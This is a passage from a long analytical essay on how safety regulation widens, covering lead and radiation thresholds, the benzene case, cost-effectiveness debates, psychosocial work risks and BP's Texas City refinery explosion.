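The lower limit proved useful in Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues found that the share of young children with blood lead at or above 5 µg/dL then rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. At the old limit of 10, they would have had far fewer cases to compare. In a 2018 newspaper essay, *The Children of Flint Were Not "Poisoned"*, Hernán Gómez and Kim Dietrich argued that "poisoned" exaggerated the exposure and stigmatised the children, whose average level was lower than the city's had been a decade earlier. Dietrich,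 who had led the Cincinnati study that helped to justify the lower limits, accepted that small amounts of lead do harm but wanted to reserve the word for worse cases.

Doctors still match their response to a child's blood lead level, and consider drugs that remove lead from the body at around 45 µg/dL. A health department can therefore lower the level that prompts concern without treating every child above it alike.

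### When severe cases become rare

New evidence explains most of the steps down to 10. Any limit might also fall because people judge each case against others they have seen recently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this with coloured dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, about half the dots came from the blue end. For one group, the experimenters then gradually reduced that share to 6%, and those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The judgments of a comparison group, whose mix stayed constant, did not shift in this way.

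The effect persisted when the experimenters warned participants that blue dots would become rare, and when they paid participants to be consistent. It also reversed when blue dots became more common, as participants became stricter about which dots they called blue. In a similar experiment with computer-generated faces, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. In the experiment closest to regulation, participants acted as an ethics committee and decided whether scientists should be allowed to run proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected proposals they would earlier have approved.

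Later work has found that the effect varies with the task and the person. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people who rarely encounter a target show the opposite shift and become less willing to report one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) studied both shifts and found that people who learned after each trial whether they had been right tended towards this conservative shift, while people who got no feedback widened the concept. Sean Devine and colleagues reported that older adults are less susceptible to the effect than younger ones, apparently because they respond more cautiously. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, ask whether the effect is universal or depends on context. An independent test of the original study may still be some way off, since FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site where researchers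 nominate studies for replication, had an open call for collaborators in August 2026.

Unlike these participants, regulators write their thresholds down. A laboratory instrument measures 12 µg/dL as 12 regardless of how many children had 40 that week, and an agency that wants to lower a threshold has to publish reasons and invite objections. Drift is more plausible where officials apply words such as "serious" or "reasonable" case by case. Officials also tend to work without feedback, because a cancer caused by a small exposure appears decades later and nobody can trace it. An inspector looking for warning signs of rare explosions may have the opposite problem and begin to miss hazards such as corroded pipes.

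The lead record cannot fully separate the two explanations, because falling exposure also made the new evidence possible. When the average child had a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL, researchers had almost no low-lead children for comparison, so they could not detect a loss at 5 µg/dL until the worst exposures had gone. Under either explanation, we would therefore expect a threshold to fall just after severe cases become rare. Telling the two apart requires reading the studies that the agency relied on, and those behind the 1985 and 1991 reductions did provide new evidence of harm at lower levels.

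Levari and colleagues also suggest that some shifts in a concept are reasonable. A shopper who finds few perfect bananas can reasonably accept speckled ones, they suggest, but a police officer who sees fewer assaults should not start counting jaywalking as assault. A regulator's shift to milder cases is reasonable only if those cases do real damage.

### Radiation below the level anyone can measure

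Researchers were eventually able to measure the harm from low doses of lead, but they may never be able to do so for radiation. Radiation doses are measured in sieverts, which weight the energy absorbed by the damage it does. At high doses, the link to cancer is well established. The NRC distinguishes tissue damage, such as skin burns, from cancer. Tissue damage appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises. Cancer occurs by chance, and a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe.

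The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that the added chance of cancer is proportional to dose, down to zero. Suppose one million people each receive 0.1 millisievert, about what Americans get from natural sources in two weeks. Multiplying people by dose gives a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert, the LNT model predicts five deaths, while a model with a threshold above 0.1 millisievert predicts none.

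No study could show which is right. At the 20% baseline that the NRC cites, about 200,000 of those million people will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone would move that number by about 400 in either direction. To detect an excess of five deaths per million at two standard deviations, researchers would need to follow about 26 billion people, roughly three times the world's population, and know the baseline exactly.

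Suppose instead that 1,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts. The collective dose is again 100 person-sieverts and the prediction is again five deaths, but each person now has an added risk of one in 200. Data from atomic bomb survivors provide evidence that risk is proportional to dose down to about this level, so five deaths is a fair estimate for this group, whereas it was a guess for the million people.

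The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advised in 2007 against adding up trivial individual doses to compute cancer deaths. The United Nations committee on radiation effects gave similar advice in 2012 about doses at or below natural background levels. Both still accept the linear model for planning protection. Their advice also bears on the man-rem arithmetic the NRC used for operator training, to the extent that much of an accident's total dose would consist of small doses to distant people.

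This position is uncomfortable because, if the linear model is true, five people die whether or not anyone can identify them, and a hundred facilities could each dismiss their own contribution as too small to count. The defence is that zero deaths is also within the margin of error. The estimated death toll can be mistaken for a finding, but at these doses it is calculated by multiplying an assumed risk by a large population.

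### "As low as reasonably achievable"

A fixed limit is not enough if no dose is known to be safe, because a worker just below it still runs some risk. In 1959 the ICRP therefore recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", which later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. American rules combined this duty with maximum doses of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public (50 and 1 millisieverts). The ICRP later recommended an average of 2 rem a year for workers, but the NRC declined to adopt this, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a lower limit. Vertical widening took place below the fixed limit instead, as companies looked for doses they could still reduce.

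ALARA's weakness is the word "reasonably". In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon LNT. The agency answered complaints about excessive cost by explaining that ALARA required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits in their place.

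In July 2026, the NRC responded with a proposed rule that would keep the linear model but remove ALARA. The agency would keep the model because no alternative has scientific consensus. It rejects limits that would treat every dose below them as harmless, and cites an analysis that puts any cancer threshold, if one exists, no higher than 1 rem, well below what workers are already allowed to receive. The agency says ALARA's test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that companies would use any available means of reducing dose. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with specific protective measures starting at specified doses.

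Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told the station that the principle was fair but that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answered that without ALARA companies lose the incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. His organisation's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the agency of bending to political pressure while confirming the science that the order had questioned. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours nuclear expansion, supported keeping LNT and, according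 to McGuire's summary, had concerns about other parts of the proposal.

Caffrey describes a real failure on the third test, since two competent inspectors can disagree about whether a plant has done enough. The economic case for removal looks weaker. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year across reactors, hospitals and all other licensees, though it says it could not quantify some benefits. Nieh expects the gain to come mainly from faster design of small reactors.

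In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reports that the proposal would leave maximum doses unchanged for most purposes, but would let some workers exceed the annual limit if they stay within a multi-year one, and let companies apply for higher dose limits for the public. Existing programmes would still comply, so actual doses would depend on whether companies keep them. Dose records could show this within a few years, but the proposal would also reduce some of the reporting.

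The executive order asked for final rules by a date the NRC calculated as 23 November 2026. The agency published its final rule on licensing hearings on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The radiation rule was still a proposal in late November, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule lists 17 February 2027 for the final version. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA for its own sites.

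### Benzene and "significant risk"

The US Supreme Court had considered the reasoning behind ALARA nearly half a century earlier, in a case about the solvent benzene. Benzene, which is also present in petrol, damages bone marrow and causes leukaemia. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed workers to breathe an average of 10 parts per million over a working day. Government researchers then found several times the expected number of leukaemia deaths among workers who had made rubber film with benzene in Ohio. Their exposures had often been far higher than 10 parts per million.

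OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves one, and so to set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve and afford. In February 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many deaths this would prevent. It reasoned that because benzene causes leukaemia, less exposure would mean less leukaemia, and the benefit might be appreciable. The oil industry sued, and an appeals court set the new limit aside.

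The Supreme Court agreed in 1980, by five votes to four and with no majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free. Before OSHA tightens a limit, it has to find that workers currently face a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly would not count as significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well. He left the wide range between these examples open, and allowed the agency to rely on reputable but disputed science and to err on the side of protection.

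Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the plurality had invented a requirement Congress never wrote. He argued that the evidence it asked for may not exist when workers need protection. His objection is strong for any chemical whose victims are few or hard to trace, because regulators then lack the evidence to restrict it. For benzene, the Ohio workers provided that evidence. Robert Rinsky and colleagues reconstructed their exposures and, in *Benzene and Leukemia* (1987), counted nine leukaemia deaths where they expected 2.7, with the risk rising steeply as cumulative exposure rose.

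OSHA used such data to estimate that exposure to 10 parts per million over a 45-year working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and exposure to 1 part per million about 10. The first figure is nearly a hundred times Stevens's marker of one in a thousand. In September 1987 the agency again set the limit at 1 part per million, and this time it remained in force.

The Court's test had therefore delayed the lower limit by nine years. The limit was still 1 part per million, but OSHA now had a much better reason for it. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that level between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. Their estimate rests on the same kind of extrapolation that OSHA had to make. Even 30 deaths would be a serious consequence of waiting for a risk assessment, although the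 agency might have completed one sooner. The assessment also showed, as the 1978 reasoning could not, that the risk at the new limit was still ten times Stevens's marker. OSHA stopped at 1 because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower. Later rulings on workplace regulators concerned other questions of authority.

### The cost of a life-year

Removing a significant risk can still be expensive. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, collected published estimates for 587 American measures and converted them to dollars per year of life saved. The median was $42,000, but costs differed widely between fields.

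| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

Falling limits would tend to produce such a gap, because the first cut in an exposure is often cheap and prevents many deaths, while each further cut costs more and prevents fewer. In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on the measures that save the most lives per dollar. Many people took that as proof that fear of chemicals was killing Americans.

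Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, examined the data behind the claim, partly with the economist Frank Ackerman. She found that the great majority of the environmental measures in the follow-up had never taken effect. Agencies had considered and rejected some of them, often because they cost too much. Money that was never spent on a rejected rule can't be redirected to vaccines, and including rejected options made regulators look more extravagant than they were.

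She also objected to discounting. Tengs and colleagues reduced the value of future life-years by 5% for each year of delay, as economists commonly do with money. At that rate, a life-year saved in 30 years counts for 0.23 of one saved today, so preventing a cancer that would appear then looks more than four times as expensive as preventing an equal loss now. Guard rails save people this year and limits on carcinogens save them decades later, so discounting itself widens the gap in cost per life-year between preventing injuries and controlling toxins. The figures also count only deaths. Most of the damage from lead is lost intelligence in children who survive, so the figures leave out nearly the whole benefit of controlling it.

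Toxin control comes out nearly sixty times as expensive as injury reduction. Discounting and omitted illness could account for a factor of ten, perhaps more, so some of the difference is probably real. Individual toxin controls can still be good value despite the high median. In 1985, for example, the EPA expected the benefits of removing lead from petrol to far exceed the costs.

Different people also pay for different safety measures. When OSHA tightens a benzene limit, oil and chemical companies pay, and if the agency holds back, the money they save does not go to a hospital. One measure can crowd out another in the way Tengs and Graham describe only if both draw on the same budget, or at least on the same inspectors and official attention. Measures within a single plant usually do share resources, so an engineer who spends a month removing the last trace of solvent from the air has a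 month less to work on the pressure valves.

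## How new kinds of harm are added

Regulators lowered the limits on lead, radiation and benzene to reduce harms they already regulated. Workplace safety has also undergone horizontal widening, the addition of new kinds of harm. It first covered crushed limbs, then scarred lungs, and later aching wrists, burnout and bullying. At every step, some employers replied that the new harm was exaggerated, that work had not caused it, or that someone else should pay.

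### From machinery to dust

In 1844 the British Parliament required textile mills to fence dangerous machinery, and factory inspectors prosecuted owners who left shafts exposed. Owners formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers in 1855 and persuaded Parliament to weaken the requirement a year later. Both sides accepted that the shafts had killed people, but they disagreed about who should pay to fence them.

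Diseases raised a further difficulty because a sick worker's body seldom shows where the illness came from. From 1897, British employers in dangerous trades had to compensate workers for "personal injury by accident", regardless of fault. In 1905, judges had to decide whether a disease could count as an accident. They accepted anthrax from infected wool because the germ had infected the worker at a particular moment, but rejected lead poisoning because it builds up gradually. Parliament settled the question in 1906 by listing six diseases that qualified for compensation, including anthrax and lead poisoning. If the list matched a worker's disease to their trade, the law presumed that the job had caused it unless the employer could show otherwise.

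The harm from dust took longer to recognize, partly because doctors easily mistook silicosis, a scarring of the lungs by silica dust, for tuberculosis. In 1930 the factory inspectors Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers had scarred lungs, and that the proportion rose steeply with years in the job. They also described how exhaust ventilation could draw the dust away. Regulations followed in 1931, though manufacturers managed to limit them to the dustiest processes.

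Company doctors in American coalfields had long treated breathlessness as ordinary "miners' asthma". Three physicians toured West Virginia disputing this, and in February 1969 some 40,000 miners went on strike until the state agreed to compensate miners for black lung. Later that year Congress passed a national scheme, with a limit on coal dust that fell to 2 milligrams per cubic metre in 1972. Three months before the strike, an explosion at Farmington had killed 78 miners and drawn the country's attention to the mines, so an accident of a kind already recognised as a safety problem helped to get a disease recognised as one too.

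### Strain injuries

Britain added telegraphists' cramp to its list of compensable diseases in 1908, but strain injuries became a large category only in the 1980s. Thousands of staff at Telecom Australia reported repetitive strain injury, and their unions pressed for compensation. Bruce Hocking, the company's doctor, found that telephonists, who typed fairly little, reported it about ten times as often as telegraphists, who typed all day. Critics such as the psychiatrist Yolande Lucire argued that the epidemic was psychological. Reports fell after the mid-1980s, although keyboards were still becoming more common.

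The evidence was better for heavier work. In 1997 the US government's occupational health institute, NIOSH, reviewed more than 600 studies and found strong evidence that combinations of force, repetition and awkward posture cause some disorders. It had already published an equation for the maximum weight a worker should lift, and two inspectors with a tape measure should get nearly the same answer from it. An assessor starts from 23 kilograms and multiplies by a factor of one or less for each feature that can make a lift harder. If the worker holds the load 50 centimetres from the ankles instead of 25, the factor for distance is 25/50 and the recommended maximum falls to 11.5 kilograms.

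European governments adopted directives on lifting and working at screens in 1990. In the United States, employers' groups attacked the science behind a national ergonomics rule, and Congress repealed it in 2001.

### Stress, bullying and overwork

Psychosocial risk is the chance that the way people organise and manage work will harm someone's mental or physical health. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek used Swedish and American surveys to argue that the most harmful jobs combine high demands with little control over how to meet them, a combination known as job strain. Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues followed British civil servants and reported in 1997 that those with persistently low control had nearly twice the odds of developing heart disease. Larger samples showed a smaller effect. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on almost 200,000 Europeans and found that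 job strain was associated with a 23% higher risk of heart disease. The increase was 43% in published studies and 16% in unpublished data, which suggests that striking results had been easier to publish.

Different people pressed for action in different countries. The psychologist Heinz Leymann documented bullying in Swedish workplaces, and Sweden issued an ordinance against it in 1993. In Japan, lawyers and widows campaigned over *karoshi*, death from overwork. In 2001 the labour ministry told compensation officers to treat a heart attack or stroke as strongly linked to work if the victim had worked over 100 hours of overtime in the previous month, or averaged over 80 hours a month over the previous two to six months. British regulators preferred guidance and in 2004 published "management standards" covering demands, control, support, relationships, role and change.

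International bodies followed. ISO 45003 (2021) gives employers guidelines on managing psychosocial risk, but no requirements. In June 2022 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, added a safe and healthy working environment to their fundamental principles and rights at work. Every member must respect these principles and rights, even if it has not ratified the conventions behind them. One of those conventions includes mental health in its definition of health. The ILO's global review, published in Polish as *Psychospołeczne środowisko pracy* (2026), acknowledges that the organisation's core safety instruments do not address psychosocial risks directly. A 2019 convention on violence and harassment was the first ILO instrument to address them explicitly.

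European law has a similar gap. The 1989 Framework Directive requires employers to assess and prevent all risks at work but does not name psychosocial ones, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks, stress and mental health at work* (2026). Unions and employers' bodies reached agreements on stress in 2004 and on harassment and violence in 2007, but these do not bind individual employers.

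On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for legislation to protect workers from psychosocial risks. Esther Lynch, head of the European trade union confederation, argued that the law already protects workers from dangerous machines and toxic chemicals and should also protect them from dangerous ways of organising work, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg's *Стресът на работа струва на Европа 620 млрд. евро годишно*. BusinessEurope and other employers' federations had wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed, according to Social Europe's *Burnout*, a commentary sympathetic to the unions. They got part of what they wanted, as members dropped a legal presumption that health impairments are work-related and asked for an impact assessment before any proposal, according to Social Europe's *Parliament Has Spoken*.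 The Commission has three months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks*, and was already preparing a "Quality Jobs Act" for the end of 2026.

Some countries have gone further. In January 2025, France's highest criminal court upheld the convictions of former France Télécom executives for "institutional" harassment over a policy of driving out thousands of staff. The Australian state of Victoria introduced binding regulations on psychological health in December 2025. American workers face many of the same hazards with little regulation or monitoring, according to the University of Washington School of Public Health's *US workers are exposed to multiple psychosocial hazards*.

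### How much harm the old boundary missed

The strongest argument for widening the concept of safety is that most people killed by their work do not die in accidents. Workplace safety would have missed these deaths if it had continued to cover only accidents.

| Estimate | Deaths from disease a year | Deaths from injury a year |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, about 2005 | 1.7 million | about 0.4 million |
| Global estimates published in 2017 | 2.40 million | 0.38 million |
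| ILO, for 2019 | 2.6 million | 0.33 million |
| WHO and ILO jointly, for 2016 | 1.5 million | 0.36 million |

The first row comes from UN News' *With job related deaths topping 2 million annually* and the third from Safety+Health's *Workplace deaths up 12% worldwide in past two decades*. Most of the change over time in the disease column is hard to interpret. *Global estimates for occupational accidents and work-related diseases* (2017) put all work-related deaths at 2.78 million, up from 2.33 million in the 2014 estimate, partly because it used new figures for the share of lung disease caused by work. The joint estimate is lower because the World Health Organization (WHO) and the ILO counted only pairs of hazard and disease for which they judged the evidence good enough.

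Researchers can count most fatal injuries, at least where countries keep records, but they have to calculate deaths from disease. They estimate how many people face a hazard and how much it raises their risk, then work out the share of all deaths from that disease that would disappear without it. If *P* is the proportion exposed and *RR* the relative risk, the share is

*P*(*RR* − 1) / [*P*(*RR* − 1) + 1].

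Long working hours are the largest item in the joint estimate. In *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week. They used a relative risk of 1.17 for heart disease and 1.35 for stroke, compared with working 35 to 40 hours. The relative risk for stroke comes from non-fatal strokes because the reviewers had rated the evidence on fatal ones inadequate. They found no added risk of heart disease below 55 hours.

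The estimated death toll depends heavily on who counts as exposed. About 8.9% of the population worked 55 or more hours a week in 2016, and using that share in the formula would give a little over 300,000 deaths. But the model counts people as exposed if they worked those hours in any single year from 2001 to 2010, on the theory that damage takes about a decade to appear. This raises the effective share to over 20% and more than doubles the toll, although some of the difference reflects the ages of the people who die.

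The published uncertainty range, 705,786 to 784,601, also looks too narrow. For heart disease, the 95% confidence interval on the added risk is 5% to 31%. The low ends of the intervals for both diseases give about 260,000 deaths, and the high ends give about 1.3 million. The researchers applied the same relative risk to every country and age group, so an error in it would shift all the results in the same direction rather than average out.

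But the main conclusion holds even if we leave every death from long hours out of the joint estimate. The remaining diseases still kill about twice as many workers as injuries do, mostly through exposure to dust, fumes and carcinogens.

In 2026 the ILO extended the method to five psychosocial risks: long hours, job strain, job insecurity, bullying, and poorly rewarded effort. It attributed 840,088 deaths a year to them. MyJoyOnline's *840,000 deaths a year linked to psychosocial risks at work* explains that the agency combined survey data on how common each risk is with published research on how much each raises the risk of illness. The estimate is less precise than a six-digit figure implies. It is only about 95,000 higher than the older figure for long hours alone, so either the other four risks add little or the two calculations are not comparable. Lynch's confederation blames stress at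 work for over 10,000 deaths a year in the EU and Britain, while the ILO attributes 112,410 to psychosocial risks in Europe and Central Asia, a region with only about twice the population.

About 93% of those deaths are from heart disease and stroke, which were already recognised as serious harms, so counting them is causal widening. The new kinds of harm appear in the ILO's other measure, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Mental disorders account for more than half of the 44.9 million years lost. Campaigners who cite the death toll to support rules on burnout are therefore using evidence for causal widening to justify adding a new kind of harm.

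### Whether rules on stress reduce it

Between 2004 and 2010, Britain's national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, ran repeated surveys to see whether its management standards were improving working conditions, and found little change in most of them. The number of people reporting stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work rose from 602,000 in 2018/19 to 964,000 in 2024/25. The pandemic accounts for some of that increase, and people may also have become more willing to describe distress as an illness and to blame their jobs for it. Surveys can't separate these explanations when they rely on people to apply a widening concept to themselves.

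European survey results are mixed. The share of employees working at high intensity rose from 27% in 2015 to nearly 40% in 2021, according to Social Europe, though interviewers visited people at home in 2015 and phoned them in 2021, during the pandemic. The share working 48 hours or more a week fell from 19% in 2005 to 11% in 2024, according to the ILO. That decline is the most encouraging figure available, because hours are the easiest of these risks to measure and EU law has limited them since 1993. The shift to part-time and service jobs probably also contributed.

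Aditya Jain, Stavroula Leka and colleagues compared European countries in 2022 and found that firms were more likely to have a plan for dealing with stress where national law mentioned it. Such plans were associated with somewhat better working conditions. Countries that legislate on stress also tend to have strong unions and active inspectors, so the comparison cannot show that the law was the cause.

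Controlled studies are rarer. Bjørnar Finnanger Garshol and colleagues randomly assigned home-care services in Norwegian municipalities to receive labour inspections, guidance or neither. In 2024 they reported little effect on sick leave or health, although the pandemic had disrupted the trial. A trial that changed the work itself had better results. Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues randomised teams in the IT division of a large American company, giving some of them more say over when and where they worked and training their managers to support them. After a year, those teams reported less burnout and stress than the others.

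Many employers choose cheaper measures, such as resilience training, mindfulness sessions and wellbeing apps. William Fleming compared British workers in 233 organisations who did or did not take part in such programmes, and reported in 2024 that participants were generally no better off. He did not assign workers to the programmes at random, and unhappy workers may be more likely to sign up. Still, the contrast with Moen and Kelly's trial suggests that a rule employers can satisfy with an app will help workers less than one that affects rotas and staffing.

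British deaths from injury at work fell from 651 employees in 1974 to 124 workers in 2024/25. Much of the decline reflects the loss of mining and heavy industry, but there is no sign that adding strain and stress reversed it by drawing attention from the core hazard. These totals are a poor guide to the risk of rare explosions.

### What dust had that stress lacks

A coal company can hang a sampler on a miner, weigh the dust it collects, and compare the result with a legal limit. If it is too high, engineers can add water sprays or move more air. Doctors can compare chest X-rays with a standard set of images. Only silica dust causes silicosis, so every case is evidence that the patient breathed too much of it.

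After the 1969 law, the rate of black lung among American miners with at least 25 years underground fell from about a third to about 5% in the late 1990s. By 2017 it had risen again to over 10% nationally and about 20% in central Appalachia, probably because companies were cutting through more silica-bearing rock to reach thin seams. Some operators had also falsified their dust samples. Measurement did not prevent the rise, but it let researchers detect it. The mine safety agency again responded with a numerical limit, halving the one for silica in 2024, but in 2025 it postponed enforcement in coal mines.

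Harm from work stress is harder to attribute in individual cases. A heart attack looks the same whether long hours, smoking or bad luck caused it. With a relative risk of 1.17, about one in seven heart deaths among people who work very long hours would not have happened otherwise (0.17 divided by 1.17), but nobody can tell which one. A court that asks whether work was more likely than not the cause would need a relative risk above 2. This is why the presumption that the European Parliament dropped mattered so much, and why employers fought it. Presumptions settled claims for lead and black lung without much injustice to employers, because work had caused most of the claimants' illnesses. Without a presumption for heart disease after overwork, employers would pay for almost no deaths, but with one they would pay for many they had not caused.

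Exposure is just as hard to measure. The ILO's list of psychosocial hazards includes low-paid or insecure work, unfair distribution of rewards, and too little or too much promotion. Two competent inspectors could easily disagree about whether someone had been promoted too much, so this hazard fails the third of the earlier tests. The ILO acknowledges that assessments of most of these hazards rely on workers' own reports, which vary with social norms and workplace culture. But it says that such reports agree reasonably well with other methods, and that averages across many workers are more reliable than single answers.

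Psychosocial hazards also differ from one another. Working hours are similar to dust as a hazard, since payroll records show them, risk seems to rise at high levels, and an employer can cut them by hiring. Japan's overtime thresholds work for these reasons, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. Bullying is harder to measure, but there are messages and witnesses to check. "Poor leadership" may be real and harmful even when an inspector can find nothing to put in a notice. A new harm is manageable when people can measure exposure without relying only on the victim, more exposure brings more illness, and the employer can reduce exposure. Hours meet these conditions much better than morale does, and putting both in a single category hides that difference.

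### The old and the new public health

People have also disagreed about which harms public health powers should cover. In 2003 the American legal scholar Richard Epstein defended what he called the "old" public health, in which governments used strong powers, such as quarantine and the closing of polluted wells, against contagion and similar threats that individuals cannot fend off alone. Supporters of the "new" public health wanted to use the field's authority against obesity, smoking and poverty as well. Epstein objected that obesity is not contagious, so calling it an epidemic wrongly implies that it justifies the same coercion. He also feared that wide regulation would make people poorer and, in the end, less healthy.

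Lawrence Gostin, a scholar of public health law, and Gregg Bloche replied the same year. They disputed Epstein's history, since earlier reformers had also taken on housing, food and factory conditions. They also thought his boundary left out too much of what now makes people ill. In rich countries, heart disease, cancer and diabetes kill far more people than infections do in an ordinary year, and advertising, prices and working conditions influence who gets them.

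The second argument has the same weakness as the ILO's count of deaths, because it shows that the harm is large but not that officials can reduce it. Smoking is the best evidence that they can. Taxes, advertising limits and bans on indoor smoking helped cut the share of American adults who smoke from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in recent years. Obesity is the best counterexample, since it rose from about 30% of American adults around 2000 to over 40% before the pandemic, despite two decades of official concern.

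Epstein argues that obesity does not entitle the state to act as it would against cholera, though he does not deny that obesity harms people. This position is easier to defend than a claim that the wider harms are imaginary. Politicians had acted on a cruder version of it in 1996, when Congress restricted federal research on gun violence. But his argument also depends on the wider field doing some damage, and there is little evidence that work on newer harms has crowded out work on infectious disease. American local health departments lost roughly a sixth of their staff between 2008 and 2019, before COVID-19 tested their capacity to control infections, but budget cuts after a recession explain most of that loss, and they affected programmes on both infections and chronic disease.

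### Risk colonisation

In 2006 Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell proposed that lists of risks also grow because regulators have to answer for their own failures. They distinguished societal risks, which threaten the public or the environment, from institutional risks, such as blame, lawsuits or loss of legitimacy, which threaten the organisation that manages the societal risks. Every regulator has limits, so it will sometimes fail. When outsiders demand that it account for its failures, it begins to describe them as risks too and manage them with the same tools. The new procedures create new ways to fail, which become further risks. Rothstein and his colleagues called this spiral "risk colonisation".

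Michael Power, an accounting scholar, had made the related argument in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who fear blame start to manage their own risk of being blamed alongside the danger they are supposed to deal with. An auditor adds disclaimers, and a doctor orders an unnecessary test. Both can call this caution, but it may not make the client or patient any safer.

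Most of the early evidence came from Britain. The Financial Services Authority, for instance, defined the risks it would regulate as threats to its own statutory objectives, one of which was public confidence in the financial system. That is suggestive, although an agency's objectives may match the public's interests quite well. In 2013 Rothstein, Olivier Borraz and Huber compared countries and found that governing by risk had spread unevenly across Europe, where it met different legal traditions and ideas about what the state owes its citizens. The spiral therefore seems to depend on how a country holds its officials to account. Nobody has measured how much of any agency's time goes to protecting itself.

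In 2002 the Court of Appeal in England advised that an employer who offers a confidential counselling service is unlikely to be in breach of its duty to a stressed employee. This gave firms a legal reason to buy counselling whether or not it reduced stress, but no comparable reason to reduce workloads. The court limited this protection in 2007, when it upheld an award to an overworked Intel employee and ruled that offering counselling had not discharged Intel's duty to cut her workload.

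## How a common minor harm can hide a rare disaster

A plant has to divide its inspectors and maintenance budget among different hazards. If it also uses a single measure of safety for all of them, managers may mistake progress against one hazard for progress against the rest. BP's managers made this mistake at its American refineries, where they judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt. That rate was falling when an explosion at the Texas City refinery in Texas killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005.

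Refiners distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually injure one worker at a time, such as slips and falls. The precautions are mostly simple and close to the worker, such as gloves, machine guards and training. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people. It depends on a large number of valves, alarms, inspections and procedures, many of which can deteriorate for years without hurting anyone.

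### What failed at Texas City

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the explosion and summarised its findings in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. During the restart of a processing unit, a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Three relief valves opened to protect the tower from high pressure and released the liquid into a disposal drum with a stack open to the air. The drum soon filled, liquid shot out of the stack, and several explosions followed. Everyone who died was in or near nine contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the unit because it was convenient for the work.

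The CSB also found that some workers in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. BP had cut spending on training, fire drills and planned maintenance shutdowns despite serious safety problems at the refinery. The agency concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed how its cuts and reorganisations affected safety.

At the CSB's urging, BP also appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its eleven members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of Safety-II. The panel reviewed all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the causes of the explosion. Its members and staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce and sent technical consultants to examine the plants. In its 2007 report, the panel found that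 BP had improved personal safety but had "mistakenly interpreted" the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

### What BP measured and rewarded

American law required employers to record injuries for OSHA, which made injuries the easiest thing to count. Companies compared their injury rates per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Process safety had no equally accepted measure.

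BP's refining business tracked eight measures in its main safety and environmental report for 2005, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment. The report for the whole group, which went to a committee of the board, also relied mainly on injury and environmental figures, although it did count uncontrolled releases. BP completed that report in July 2006, more than a year after the explosion.

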